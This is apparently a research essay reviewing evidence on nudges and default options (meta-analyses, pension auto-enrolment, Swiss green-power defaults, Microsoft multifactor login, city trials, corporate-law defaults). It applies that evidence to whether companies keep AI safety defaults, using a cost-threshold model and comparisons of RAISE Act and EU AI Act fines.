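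In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) rejected both the original average and the corrected ones as useless for judging any particular nudge. They looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served some customers 50% more pasta and they ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study said it involved no nudging. The most negative effect on food choices, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in their own section, which the researchers had expected to put people off those dishes.

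Simmons and colleagues also thought the corrections gave some absurd results. Maier's method implied that every nudge about money, including a default for car insurance, has a true effect of zero. Simmons and colleagues added that publication bias could make defaults look less effective than they are, since researchers may not bother to test a default whose effect seems obvious.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's group said that with hindsight they would have titled their paper "No Overall Evidence", but they defended averaging. Most people would choose a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 ratings over one with 5 stars from two, because they assume that two perfect ratings are partly luck. Small trials call for the same caution. A trial of bedtime reminders had reported an effect of 1.18 among 20 teenagers, but when they combined it with the results for similar nudges, their best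 estimate was 0.07. They calculated that only 21.5% of the nudges in academic studies have a true effect above 0.3.

The reply is convincing for small, noisy studies like the one on bedtime reminders. It is less convincing for large studies, because combining a precise estimate with an average changes it very little. The frequent failure of reminders is therefore not a reason to doubt a default that worked on thousands of people.

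The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack challenged the near-zero average in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* About 91% of the effects in the data are positive, but the corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero implies that almost half of nudges push people the wrong way, which fits the data only if researchers found many harmful effects and didn't publish them. Schimmack argued that the data fit another explanation equally well, in which few nudges backfire, most have very little effect and a minority have a large one.

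Schimmack analysed only the positive results, using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, and estimated their average effect at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. About 72% of the significant results should be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. This is good evidence that many of the published successes are real, but 0.37 doesn't predict the effect of a new nudge, because nobody can know beforehand that its result will be positive. The average of the positive results alone would be above zero even if nudges did harm as often as good.

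In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues published *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, in which they applied a later version of Maier's method to 144 effects from 91 field studies. The studies tested ways to get households and individuals to act more sustainably without paying or compelling them. The average effect was only 0.09 before correction and zero after it, and the data were about 64 times as probable if the true average was zero as if it was not.

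That result depends on how one treats small studies. Nearly all the weight went to a model that treats larger effects in smaller studies as bias. But those larger effects may be real, because researchers can take more care with each household when they have 50 than when they have 50,000. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this type, the average was 0.06 and the evidence became inconclusive.

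Most of the environmental studies tested information, comparisons with other households and similar methods. Only 11 effects came from the "nudges" category, the closest to defaults. For these, the correction cut the average from 0.35 to 0.17, and the evidence slightly favoured a real effect. The study therefore weakens the case for information and comparisons more than the case for defaults. It also isn't an independent check on Maier's method, since František Bartoš helped write both papers.

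### Defaults on their own

In the first version of their analysis, Mertens and colleagues estimated the average effect of a default at 0.62, the top of the range for the nine types of nudge they compared.

Neither of the 2022 reanalyses gave a corrected figure for defaults alone. The closest is the figure Maier and colleagues gave for "structure" nudges, which include defaults but also other changes, such as to the range of options on offer. Correction lowered the average effect of these nudges from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23, and the data were three times as probable if there was a real effect as if there was none.

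Szaszi and colleagues went further in 2022 and named defaults as an exception to their warning about nudges. They relied on *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 58 sets of data covering 73,675 people. Every study compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The average effect was 0.68. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, presetting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

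Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who together published the best-known study of organ-donation defaults in 2003, have some stake in whether the evidence that defaults work holds up. Johnson helped write the 2019 analysis, and Goldstein helped write the 2022 warning.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for publication bias. One of their tests fills in studies that seem to be missing. It added eight studies with larger effects than average, which raised the overall effect from 0.68 to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied the same type of test to all nudges, it cut the average effect to 0.08, so it can detect bias that inflates effects when there is a lot of it. But Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that another of their tests, which found no significant bias, is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do.

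Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and significant, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. Defaults can backfire even when they seem helpful. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues describes a colonoscopy study in which some patients received an appointment with a preset date and time, while others had to book their own. Attendance was 22% lower among those with the preset appointment.

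Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. They also had larger effects when people were likely to see the preset option as a recommendation, or as something they already had. Defaults that were harder to leave did not have larger effects, but that may be because few of the studies made opting out difficult. Chile, by contrast, once required people who refused to be organ donors to provide a notarised statement, where previously they had only to tick a box. The analysis is therefore weak evidence about the effect of making opting out difficult, and a cloud company could make it as difficult as it liked.

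Organ donation is the most famous case. In countries that register people as donors unless they object, registration is nearly 60 percentage points higher than in countries where people have to sign up. Countries differ in many other ways, so an experiment is better evidence. Researchers, including Johnson, have since retested the default in 11 groups of participants. The 2025 review reports a significant effect in ten of the groups, with effect sizes from about 0.2 to 0.9. The effect replicated well, though its size varied widely even when the choice was the same.

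The table converts the main estimates into the share of people who would end up with the preset option if 50% would have chosen it without a default.

| Source | What it covers | Effect (d) | Share with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues, uncorrected | 58 results for defaults | 0.68 | 81% |
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | Defaults, first published version | 0.62 | 79% |
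| Maier and colleagues, corrected | Structure nudges, most precise results | 0.23 | 61% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected | Structure nudges, all results | 0.12 | 56% |
| Organ-donation retests | 11 groups of participants | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60% to 89% |

The time people have to decide may explain part of the spread. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. Presetting the desired option helped when people had to decide quickly, but made little or no difference when they had longer. If this holds more widely, defaults will probably work less well on organisations, because a company can take weeks over a decision that a participant in an experiment makes in seconds.

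Large experiments in real workplaces show that defaults can have big effects outside the laboratory. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied 7,404 employees at two British firms that offered short-term savings accounts funded from wages. The researchers randomly decided which employees would have to sign up and which would have to opt out. Nine months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher in the opt-out group. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large in a sample that size, but publication bias could make such results look more typical than they are.

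### Trials by government nudge units

The best remedy for publication bias is to count every trial, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), which compared 126 randomised trials from the two largest nudge units in the United States (teams that test nudges for government agencies) with 26 trials from academic journals.

The academic nudges raised the behaviour they targeted by 8.7 percentage points on average, or about 33% of its starting level. The nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4 points, or about 8%. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) attribute 60% to 70% of the difference to publication bias. The rest must have other causes, such as differences in the nudges.

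None of this measures defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left nudges that change a default out of their comparison. It would be wrong to assume that default effects are also about six times too large. But the comparison shows how misleading a published literature on nudges can be, and no complete record of default trials exists to show whether the literature on defaults is more reliable. (An average gain of 1.4 points can also be worth having when a nudge costs almost nothing and reaches millions of people.)

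Researchers who preregister a study commit to its design and analysis beforehand, so they can't search the data afterwards for the best-looking result. According to the 2025 review, preregistered studies of all kinds of nudges have an average effect of 0.23, about half of Mertens and colleagues' figure. These studies show that nudges can work when researchers have less room to flatter the results, although a failed preregistered study can still go unpublished.

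### How long the effect of a default lasts

Even a large, real effect can fade, and retirement saving is the best place to check for this because employers keep records for years. Choi and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic savings policies. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after a policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before, who were not subject to it.

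Four of the firms introduced only automatic enrolment. Earlier research had mostly measured its effect over a short period, or only among workers who stayed. Choi and colleagues first followed that approach, then accounted for more of what happened later.

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, assumed to continue | 2.20% |
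| Contributions over five years | 1.84% |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.48% |
| Savings withdrawn after leaving the job | 0.62% |

For a worker who earns $50,000, the estimate falls from $1,100 a year to $310.

The first drop occurred because workers who weren't enrolled automatically started to catch up. They were less passive than the usual account of defaults suggests. At the four firms, about half of the workers still there after five years had changed their savings rate at least twice since their first few months.

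The second drop comes from rules that let workers keep their employer's contributions only if they stay long enough. Some of the firms required more than three years. Many workers left sooner and lost that money.

Withdrawals caused the largest drop. Across the nine firms, workers took out an average of 42% of their savings as cash when they left. Automatic enrolment had created many small accounts, which people tend to cash out. An employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 without the worker's consent.

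Automatic enrolment at one firm had almost no lasting effect, although its default savings rate, 5% of income, was the highest of the four. When the period for opting out ended, new workers there were saving 2.3% of income more than those hired earlier. By the end of their first year, the gap was 0.6% of income. This seems to be partly because some workers stayed at the default when they would otherwise have chosen a higher rate. Similarly, a company might keep a preset safety filter when it would otherwise have chosen a stricter one.

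The fall from 2.20% to 0.62% probably overstates how fast a safety default would erode. Lost employer contributions and cashed-out savings account for more than three-quarters of the fall, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a bank's decision about a filter. The catching up does have an obvious counterpart, but it reduced the effect by only about a sixth on its own. The figures also come from only four firms, so a larger sample might give a different average.

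Some of the firms also used automatic escalation, which raises a worker's savings rate by 1% of income each year unless the worker objects. An early opt-out rate for these increases was misleading. A well-known study reported that about 85% of workers accepted them, but at nearly all of the employers studied, the data ended before the first increase was due, so the researchers could count only those who had objected in advance. Choi and colleagues checked whether savings rates rose on the scheduled dates at 21 firms. They found that only 43% of workers accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third.

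Some of those who didn't accept were already saving at or above the level where the increases stopped. Excluding them, acceptance was 54% at first and 39% by the third date. In a larger set of plans run by Vanguard, acceptance stayed at about 60% in each of the first three years. But these rates overstate the effect, because most of the workers who accepted would have raised their savings at a similar pace anyway.

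The same mistake would be easy to make with a safety default. Suppose a cloud company turns its safety filter on by default for 100 banks and leaves it off by default for another 100. After a month, 90 banks in the first group have the filter on, compared with 20 in the second. Over the next three years, 30 banks in the first group turn it off when they update their models, while 25 in the second turn it on after reading about accidents elsewhere. The filter is now on at 60 banks in the first group and 45 in the second, so the default's effect has fallen from 70 percentage points to 15. The company could not have predicted this drop from the 10% opt-out rate in the first month. To measure the lasting effect, it would have to keep checking both groups.

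## Whether organisations stay with defaults

Most research on defaults has tested individuals, and there are good reasons to think companies behave differently. In *Effectiveness of Planning Prompts on Organizations' Likelihood to File Their Overdue Taxes*, Robitaille, House and Mazar (2020) explained why nudges might work less well on organisations. Companies have training, procedures and software that leave less room for snap judgements. In experiments, groups generally decide more rationally than individuals. People in groups also feel less personally responsible, so moral pressure may affect them less. A large company can employ specialists to review its contracts every year.

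Other features of organisations should make defaults harder to leave. Changing a setting may need approval from a manager, a lawyer and an IT department, none of whom gains from the change. *Do Behavioral Nudges Work on Organizations?* (Mažar, Robitaille and House, 2021) also points to biases found only in groups, such as members leaving the work to one another. Employers were slow to adopt automatic pension enrolment even after Congress removed the legal risks, which suggests that such inertia can be strong.

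### Green electricity for Swiss businesses

The best direct test is *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021), which studied two Swiss electricity suppliers that made renewable power their standard product, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. Before the change, customers who made no choice received conventional power, which was mostly nuclear at the second supplier. Afterwards, they received renewable power at a slightly higher price unless they opted out.

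The suppliers had about 234,000 household customers and 9,000 business customers, according to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*. The table combines the Warwick figures with later ones for the second supplier, which come from Gewinner's doctoral thesis, *Default Rules as a Soft Incentive in Promoting Renewable Energy Uptake* (2019).

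| Customers | On conventional power before | On conventional power after | Still on green power later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier, households | 97% | 15% | 80% in year six |
| First supplier, small and medium firms | 97% | 23% | 71% in year six |
| Second supplier, households | 98.8% | 11% | 88% after a year |
| Second supplier, small and medium firms | 99.3% | 15.3% | 83% after a year |

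Firms opted out somewhat more often than households, but most of them stayed. The default also lasted. At the first supplier, the share of firms on green power fell by only about six percentage points between the change and year six. (Most of the business customers belonged to the second supplier, so this long-run figure comes from a much smaller group.)

Staying with green power cost the firms little. At the second supplier, businesses paid 0.12 Swiss francs per kilowatt-hour for green power during the day and 0.11 for conventional power. The median business used about 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so it could have saved roughly 300 francs a year by opting out. Opting out meant phoning the supplier or logging in to a website with a code from a letter. If that took a manager half an hour, at 100 francs an hour, the first year's saving would have been six times the cost. Some firms may have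 wanted green power, but others probably never worked out what they could save.

The supplier didn't make that calculation easy. Gewinner read its letters to customers and found the price of the cheaper product only in a postscript, which looked intentional. Businesses that stayed with the green default in 2016 also paid, on average, the same rate as they had for conventional power in 2015, so their bills may have given them little reason to look for a cheaper option. Some may not have known they had a choice. Companies that know exactly what a default costs them would be a harder test of whether organisations stay with defaults.

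Firms with larger electricity bills were barely more likely to opt out. Gewinner divided the customers into four equal groups by how much electricity they used, and measured how far the share on renewable power had risen a year after the change. Among businesses, the rise was 83.4 percentage points in the group that used least and 81.5 in the group that used most. The difference was larger among households, where the rise was 90.6 points in the group that used least and 82.8 in the group that used most.

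The businesses in the top group used at least 48,000 kilowatt-hours, so opting out would have saved them at least 480 francs a year, which is still a small amount for most firms. Customers who used more than 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year bought their power on the free market and kept their old contracts. The test at the second supplier therefore mostly excluded the firms that had the most to gain from opting out and were most likely to employ someone to notice.

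Customers' own views seem to have mattered. Women who owned businesses were about 8% more likely than men to keep the green default. In AZoLifeSciences' *Tackling climate change using green energy* (2021), Liebe attributed part of this difference to women's greater concern for the environment. If owners' attitudes affect the choice, many of these firms were probably deciding much as a household would, without a committee or purchasing department. Local interests may have mattered too. *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017) found that 27% of customers in the municipality with a nuclear power station were on conventional power after the change, compared with 11% in places further away. Nearly all of those customers were households.

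The study compared customers before and after the change, without random assignment or a group that kept the old default. The second supplier also cut the surcharge for green power from 0.03 to 0.01 francs at the same time, which could have attracted some customers. But conventional power was still cheaper, and without the new default, customers would have had to sign up for green power. It is hard to think of anything except the default that could have moved more than 80% of the firms to a more expensive product on a single date. The exact difference between firms and households is less certain, because they paid different prices and used very different amounts of power.

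The supplier probably earned more from green power, as Gewinner noted, so it had a commercial reason to choose this default. A cloud company whose safety filter annoys paying customers has a reason to leave the filter off.

### Security settings in a cloud service

A closer parallel to the bank's filter is a login system that Microsoft sells to businesses, now called Entra. An organisation can use it to require multifactor login, the kind of second identity check that GitHub imposed on programmers. Microsoft (2023) described what happened as it tried to get more organisations to do so:

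| Year | What Microsoft did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Promoted multifactor login | 0.7% of active users had it |
| 2018 | Made it free for every customer | 1.8% a year later |
| 2019 | Turned it on by default for new customers | More than 80% kept the default |
| 2022 | Began turning it on for existing customers that had never changed their security settings | More than 94% kept the default |

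By late 2023, just over 37% of users had multifactor login, and the defaults accounted for more than half of that use. The shift to remote work during the pandemic had also helped increase it.

Microsoft's experience with multifactor login suggests that presetting a safe option can achieve far more than making it free. Microsoft estimates that multifactor login prevents more than 99% of account takeovers, yet after it had been free for a year, hardly any more organisations were using it. Even without the charge, someone still had to set the system up and persuade the staff to use it.

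These figures come from Microsoft, which had no control group, and they don't entirely agree. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020) wrote that, by Microsoft's most optimistic measure, about 9% of business users ever encountered multifactor login, several times the 1.8% reported for about the same time. Still, on either measure few organisations chose it for themselves, and most kept it when it was preset.

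The retention rates come from organisations that were likely to keep the defaults. Among existing customers, Microsoft began with those that were "a good fit", as Weinert (2022) explained in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*. They had no access policies of their own and weren't using old software that the new settings would block. Many had no IT team. An administrator could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. The 94% is good evidence about small organisations that rarely look at their settings, but much weaker evidence about a large bank with a security department.

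The first opt-out figures were also too optimistic, as they have been in pension research. In January 2020, only a few hundred of more than 60,000 new customers had left Microsoft's default. By 2023, Microsoft claimed only that more than 80% of new customers kept it. Weinert reported that most of the early leavers had switched to Microsoft's more flexible access policies, which many organisations use to set stricter rules. Leaving the default in this way can improve security, whereas a bank that turned off its chatbot's safety filter to win back customers would be leaving the default to loosen its rules.

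Microsoft has since extended the approach to organisations with more complicated needs. By February 2024, it had given more than 500,000 of them preset access policies that only recorded what they would have blocked, according to Gupta's *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID* (2024). Microsoft's *Managed Policies* (2026) states that such policies take effect after at least 45 days unless the customer turns them off.

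Microsoft has also made parts of the default harder to avoid. Employees could once delay registering for multifactor login by 14 days, but Gupta (2024) announced in *Update to security defaults* that Microsoft was removing this option. Microsoft stopped relying on a default for the most powerful accounts. By April 2025 it was enforcing multifactor login for everyone who signed in to its main administration sites, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

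The company had taken the same approach with consumers in 2013, when it began to block anyone who hadn't added a second way to prove their identity within 60 days. All consumer accounts more than 60 days old now have one. The company could impose this because it controlled the rules for consumer accounts, while business customers set their own. Its record supports using defaults to reach organisations that would otherwise do nothing. It also shows why whoever controls access might want a requirement where one careless user can do a lot of damage.

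### Cheap, proven and not adopted

Microsoft's customers ignored a free and effective measure until it was preset, and American cities did something similar with changes they had tested themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a nudge unit. In a typical trial, a city rewrote a letter about unpaid traffic fines in plainer language, sent the old and new versions to different people and counted how many in each group paid.

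The conditions for adopting these changes were unusually good. City staff had helped design them, any legal or political objections had been resolved before the trial, the changes cost little, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year asking every department whether it had used the new version after its trial. The cities had adopted 20 of the 73 changes, or 27%.

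The strength of the evidence barely affected whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes that had produced a statistically significant improvement, and 25% of those that had made no difference or made things worse. They adopted 38% of the changes in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, but chance could explain that gap.

Whether a city kept a message after the trial depended on whether it had already been sending a version of it. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that changed an existing letter or email, but kept the message in only 6 of the 52 trials (12%) that introduced a new one. Two of the new messages that cities dropped had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers and staff of nudge units, to predict the results. On average, they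 expected cities to keep existing messages more often than new ones by 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this gap was organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month can adopt the better version by editing a template, but a city starting a new letter has to find staff and set up a process for sending it. When cities dropped a new message, they generally sent nothing in its place. Money doesn't explain the gap, which was about the same for emails and texts, even though these cost almost nothing to send. It also doesn't seem to be that better-run cities had more existing messages, since the gap appeared between trials in the same city.

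The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. Employees thought leaders making adoption a priority would help most, more than money, staff or training. They thought stronger evidence and reminders would help least.

Trials were not randomly assigned to use an existing message, and only 21 did. But the gap stayed at about 60 percentage points after the researchers accounted for many other differences between the trials. The study also covers every eligible trial, including the failures, so it avoids the publication bias that makes much nudge research hard to trust.

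The finding weakens the argument that companies will adopt safety practices once they are cheap enough. Even a cheap, proven practice can disappear because nobody is responsible for continuing it. Competition might make companies quicker than cities to adopt useful changes, but DellaVigna and colleagues list studies in which firms were slow too. When researchers showed 132 football manufacturers in Pakistan a more efficient way to make balls, only 14% adopted it. Nine years after consultants introduced 38 management practices at 17 Indian textile firms, their plants were using 46% of them. These firms passed up opportunities to make money, so they could presumably pass up cheap safety measures too.

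An AI developer could use this inertia by building tests for dangerous abilities into the release process that engineers already follow. A test that runs automatically in that process is more likely to last than one that needs a new team. The Joint Commitment calls for new internal teams and board committees, which are more like the cities' new messages. These teams and committees start with the support of senior leaders, which the city employees thought mattered most, but that support could fade.

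### Letters about overdue taxes

In an experiment, Robitaille and colleagues tested whether organisations respond to a nudge even when they already have a financial reason to act. In Ontario, Canada, organisations with payrolls above $400,000 must file an annual return for a health tax. Those that file late owe an immediate penalty of 5% of the tax due, another 1% for each further month, and interest. More than 6,000 missed the deadline in each of the two years studied.

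The researchers randomly assigned the late filers to receive either the government's usual notice or a rewritten one. The usual notice told organisations to file immediately. The new one gave step-by-step instructions on where and how to file, and a specific date ten days after the letter was posted.

| | Usual notice | New notice |
|---|---|---|
| Filed within ten days, first year | 16.1% | 22.5% |
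| Filed within ten days, second year | 20.7% | 28.8% |
| Average days to file, first year | 51 | 47 |
| Average days to file, second year | 45 | 39 |

At least 97% of the organisations had filed this tax before, so the new letter contained little that was new to them. Forgetfulness or procrastination therefore probably caused some of the delay, even though it was costing the organisations money. This is stronger evidence that a nudge can influence organisations than the Swiss study, because the letters were assigned at random and the result was repeated. But the effect was much smaller than in the Swiss study, and more than 70% of the organisations that received the new letter still missed its date. After ten days, the government also began phoning late filers and sending them further letters, and within a few months those who had received the old notice had caught up.

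Receiving the new letter one year did not make an organisation more likely to file on time the next year. But the letter worked just as well on organisations that had received it before, so the government could keep using it. AI companies would probably also need a reminder for every safety report.

The letter was not a default, since an organisation that did nothing remained late. It also reminded organisations of a legal duty backed by penalties, so the experiment supports adding nudges to a binding rule more than replacing one. Appeals to conscience may be even less effective. Robitaille and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Barak Ariel in which a moral appeal failed to improve organisations' tax compliance and even reduced revenue. That result is discouraging for documents such as the Dumfries House Principles.

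### Default rules in company law

The organisations in these studies were mostly small or had little at stake. Company law offers evidence about large corporations with expensive lawyers. Many of the rules American states set for corporations are defaults, which a company can change in its charter, the document that sets out how it is governed.

Listokin (2009), in *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?*, studied optional state laws that hinder hostile takeovers, in which a buyer gains control of a company against its board's wishes. Some states have a "fair price" law, which discourages buyers from paying a high price for enough shares to take control and then forcing the remaining shareholders to accept less. In Georgia, this law covers only companies that opt in, while in many other states it covers every company that doesn't opt out. Comparing companies' charters under the two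 systems can show whether the default affects how many companies end up covered.

Listokin analysed a database of corporate charters and found that defaults matter in corporate law, as Ayres reported in *Menus Matter*. Listokin concluded that optional corporate laws make "an enormous difference" to outcomes. This is notable because a successful takeover can cost the chief executive their job, and corporations can easily afford to have a lawyer review their charters. However, the study wasn't an experiment. Companies can choose the state in which they incorporate, so some may have picked one because they liked its defaults.

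In an earlier version of *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do?*, Listokin reported that companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured management than those that favoured investors. This is to be expected, because the board usually has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Directors can therefore keep a default they like by proposing nothing, whatever the shareholders want. They can also start the process of removing a default they dislike.

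A default can last even without inertia if the people able to change it benefit from it. But if an AI developer's release procedure delays a profitable launch, the developer's managers have both a reason and the power to change it. The default would probably last longer if changing it required the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from a faster launch, such as the independent board committee in the Joint Commitment, though the committee's directors would still have to be willing to refuse.

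### From small businesses to frontier developers

Together, these studies make it hard to argue that organisations always weigh up a default and leave it when another option would serve them better. But in most of the studies, staying with the default cost very little. The typical Swiss business paid about 300 francs extra a year, and Microsoft's customers paid nothing extra, though their staff had to spend some time registering. Staying also gave rivals no advantage, since a bakery doesn't lose customers to its competitors by paying 300 francs more for electricity. Takeover rules involved higher stakes, but the defaults most likely to last were the ones managers liked.

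A frontier developer's most important safety decisions differ on each of these points. Delaying a release for a month could cost it a lot of revenue and let a competitor launch first. Its executives follow release dates closely, so they are unlikely to overlook a default that delays a release. A frontier developer also mostly sets its own defaults, whereas an outside supplier set them for the Swiss firms and Microsoft's customers. None of these studies varied the gain from opting out enough to find the point at which most firms would do so. The 83% retention rate for green power among firms at the second Swiss supplier is therefore a poor guide to how many AI companies would keep an expensive safeguard.

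The evidence is more useful for companies that deploy AI models made by others. If a cloud company turned on an accurate filter by default, and it rarely blocked harmless requests, most of the company's smaller customers would probably keep it. They would have little to gain from turning it off, and many would never open the settings. Defaults might also work for minor practices inside a frontier developer that cost little and that no executive has a strong reason to stop, such as keeping detailed logs of what its AI systems do.

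The protection a default provides also depends on how much harm results when a few organisations opt out. If 17% of Swiss firms use conventional power, the country still gets most of the environmental benefit because the rest use green power. A safeguard against a catastrophic attack may fail if even one developer drops it, because an attacker needs only one model without it. If the five frontier developers that signed the Joint Commitment kept such a safeguard at the same rate as the Swiss firms kept green power, about one of the five would drop it.

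## How much gain it takes for a company to abandon a safe default

A firm that pays an extra 300 francs a year rather than leave a default would presumably leave it to save $3 million. Most companies would leave the default at some point between those sums. A simple model can illustrate what that point depends on, though no study has fitted the model to companies.

### A threshold for leaving

In the model, a company keeps the safe default as long as

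F + qD ≥ G

where

- F is the opt-out cost
- q is the chance of a penalty for leaving, and D is the size of that penalty
- G is the gain from leaving: the running costs saved plus any advantage over rivals, minus the harm the company expects to suffer itself.

Presetting the safe option raises F, cheaper compliance lowers G, and a binding rule adds qD.

Suppose an electricity supplier moves a small bakery onto a green tariff that costs $60 more a year. To switch back, the owner would have to spend an hour comparing tariffs and filling in a form, and values that hour at $80. An owner who considers only the first year keeps the green tariff, because the $60 saving is less than $80. But the owner would spend the hour only once and save $60 every year. Over three years the gain from switching, G, is $180, so an owner who thinks that far ahead switches.

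Some real green defaults cost even less. *How much can we nudge?* describes a German trial in which a green default raised uptake tenfold and cost the average household only about ten euros a year. It is harder to explain by effort alone why the Swiss firms typically paid 300 francs extra.

The model makes a testable prediction only if F has an upper limit. If F could also include inattention or a preference for green power, it would mean whatever kept the company at the default, and the model would fit any result.

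### A delay worth $13 million

We can estimate such a ceiling for a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Suppose a developer of this size has a release procedure that holds back each new model for extra safety tests, and the delay costs it 1% of one week's revenue. G is then about $13 million.

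To skip the tests, an executive has to sign a waiver. Suppose lawyers, engineers and managers spend $500,000 worth of time preparing it, which is a high estimate. At $1,000 an hour, they would have to spend 13,000 hours on it before F reached $13 million, which is more than six people's full-time work for a year. A slow procedure could deter the developer more than a laborious one, because the developer would gain nothing from a waiver that took as long to get as the tests take to run. But the managers who want the launch usually control the procedure and can shorten it.

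A small fine, such as the RAISE Act's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, doesn't change the result. Even if the developer were certain to pay the full $1 million, F + qD would be $1.5 million, far less than $13 million. The Act (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*) lists a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework as a violation, so skipping a delay that the framework promised would count, but skipping one that appeared only in an internal procedure might not.

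The Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table shows how likely each maximum fine would have to be to keep the developer at the default if F is $500,000. The European figure assumes that skipping the tests breaks the EU AI Act and that annual revenue is four times the quarterly figure, or $68 billion.

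| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance needed to hold the default |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Too small even if certain |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | Too small even if certain |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violation | $30 million | 42% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | About $2 billion | 0.6% |

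A fixed fine matters less as a company grows, while a fine tied to turnover grows with it. But regulators may impose much less than the maximum. New York's Act, for instance, ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

The calculation leaves out several things that could keep the developer at the default:

- **Reputation.** If the news drove away customers who provide one dollar in every 5,000 of annual revenue, the developer would lose about $13 million in a year. This matters only if outsiders find out.
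- **Repeat penalties.** If the attorney general treated the skipped tests as five separate violations, the fines could add up to $13 million.
- **Liability.** The RAISE Act gives private individuals no right to sue, but victims of an accident might sue under other laws.
- **Accidents that hurt the developer.** If skipping the tests brought a 1% chance of an accident that cost the developer $1 billion, G would fall by $10 million to $3 million. The fine for a later violation would then be enough, if it were certain.

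The 1% figure is also a guess. Some customers would buy the model a week later anyway, so the developer would postpone that revenue rather than lose it. Serving customers also costs money, so the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the same quarter. But a customer who leaves for a rival during the delay may stay away for years.

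Companies don't decide only by such financial calculations. Anthropic, for example, has delayed training its next model even though no law requires it to. The calculations are more useful for identifying which policies are too weak to work through financial incentives alone than for predicting what a particular company will do.

Making compliance cheaper could work where a preset and a small fine fail. If engineers cut the cost of the tests by a factor of about 29, as Anthropic did with the computing its classifiers need, G would fall from $13 million to about $450,000. The $500,000 waiver would then be enough to keep a company on the default. But some tests take time no matter how cheap computing becomes, for example because people have to try to break the model and then study what happened.

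### A default with a rising price

The best evidence on how a default weakens as it gets more expensive comes from airline passengers. *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs* (Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2022) studied a website where passengers of a large European airline group could pay to offset their flights' carbon emissions. Customers used a slider to choose how fast the offset would happen. At the fast end they paid for sustainable aviation fuel, and at the slow end for planting trees, which would take 20 years to offset the emissions. For one economy passenger from Zurich to Los Angeles, the fuel cost about €417 and the trees about €13.

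The slider stopped at a preset point between 8 and 18 years, and the customer could then move it and watch the price change. The data cover 11,159 customers and 30,522 trips between December 2019 and February 2020.

Overall, 43% of customers kept the default offset. About half kept it when it cost less than €50 more than the cheapest offset. That share fell as the extra cost rose, and reached zero at about €800. The most expensive default that anyone kept cost €776. Among customers who moved the slider, 65% chose a cheaper offset than the default.

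The threshold model predicts this gradual fall if people have different thresholds. But moving the slider took almost no effort, so F can't have been mainly the effort of leaving. Some customers may have taken the preset point as a recommendation, and others may have wanted a faster offset than trees alone could provide. About half also left when staying cost them little, which fits the model only if they cared about something besides the price.

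The study includes only people who bought an offset, so it leaves out anyone whom the preset price put off completely. The website also didn't assign the preset points fully at random. For a customer with typical emissions, the default cost about €11 to €65 more than the cheapest option, so few customers can have faced very high prices, and the €800 figure probably depends on a small number of expensive trips.

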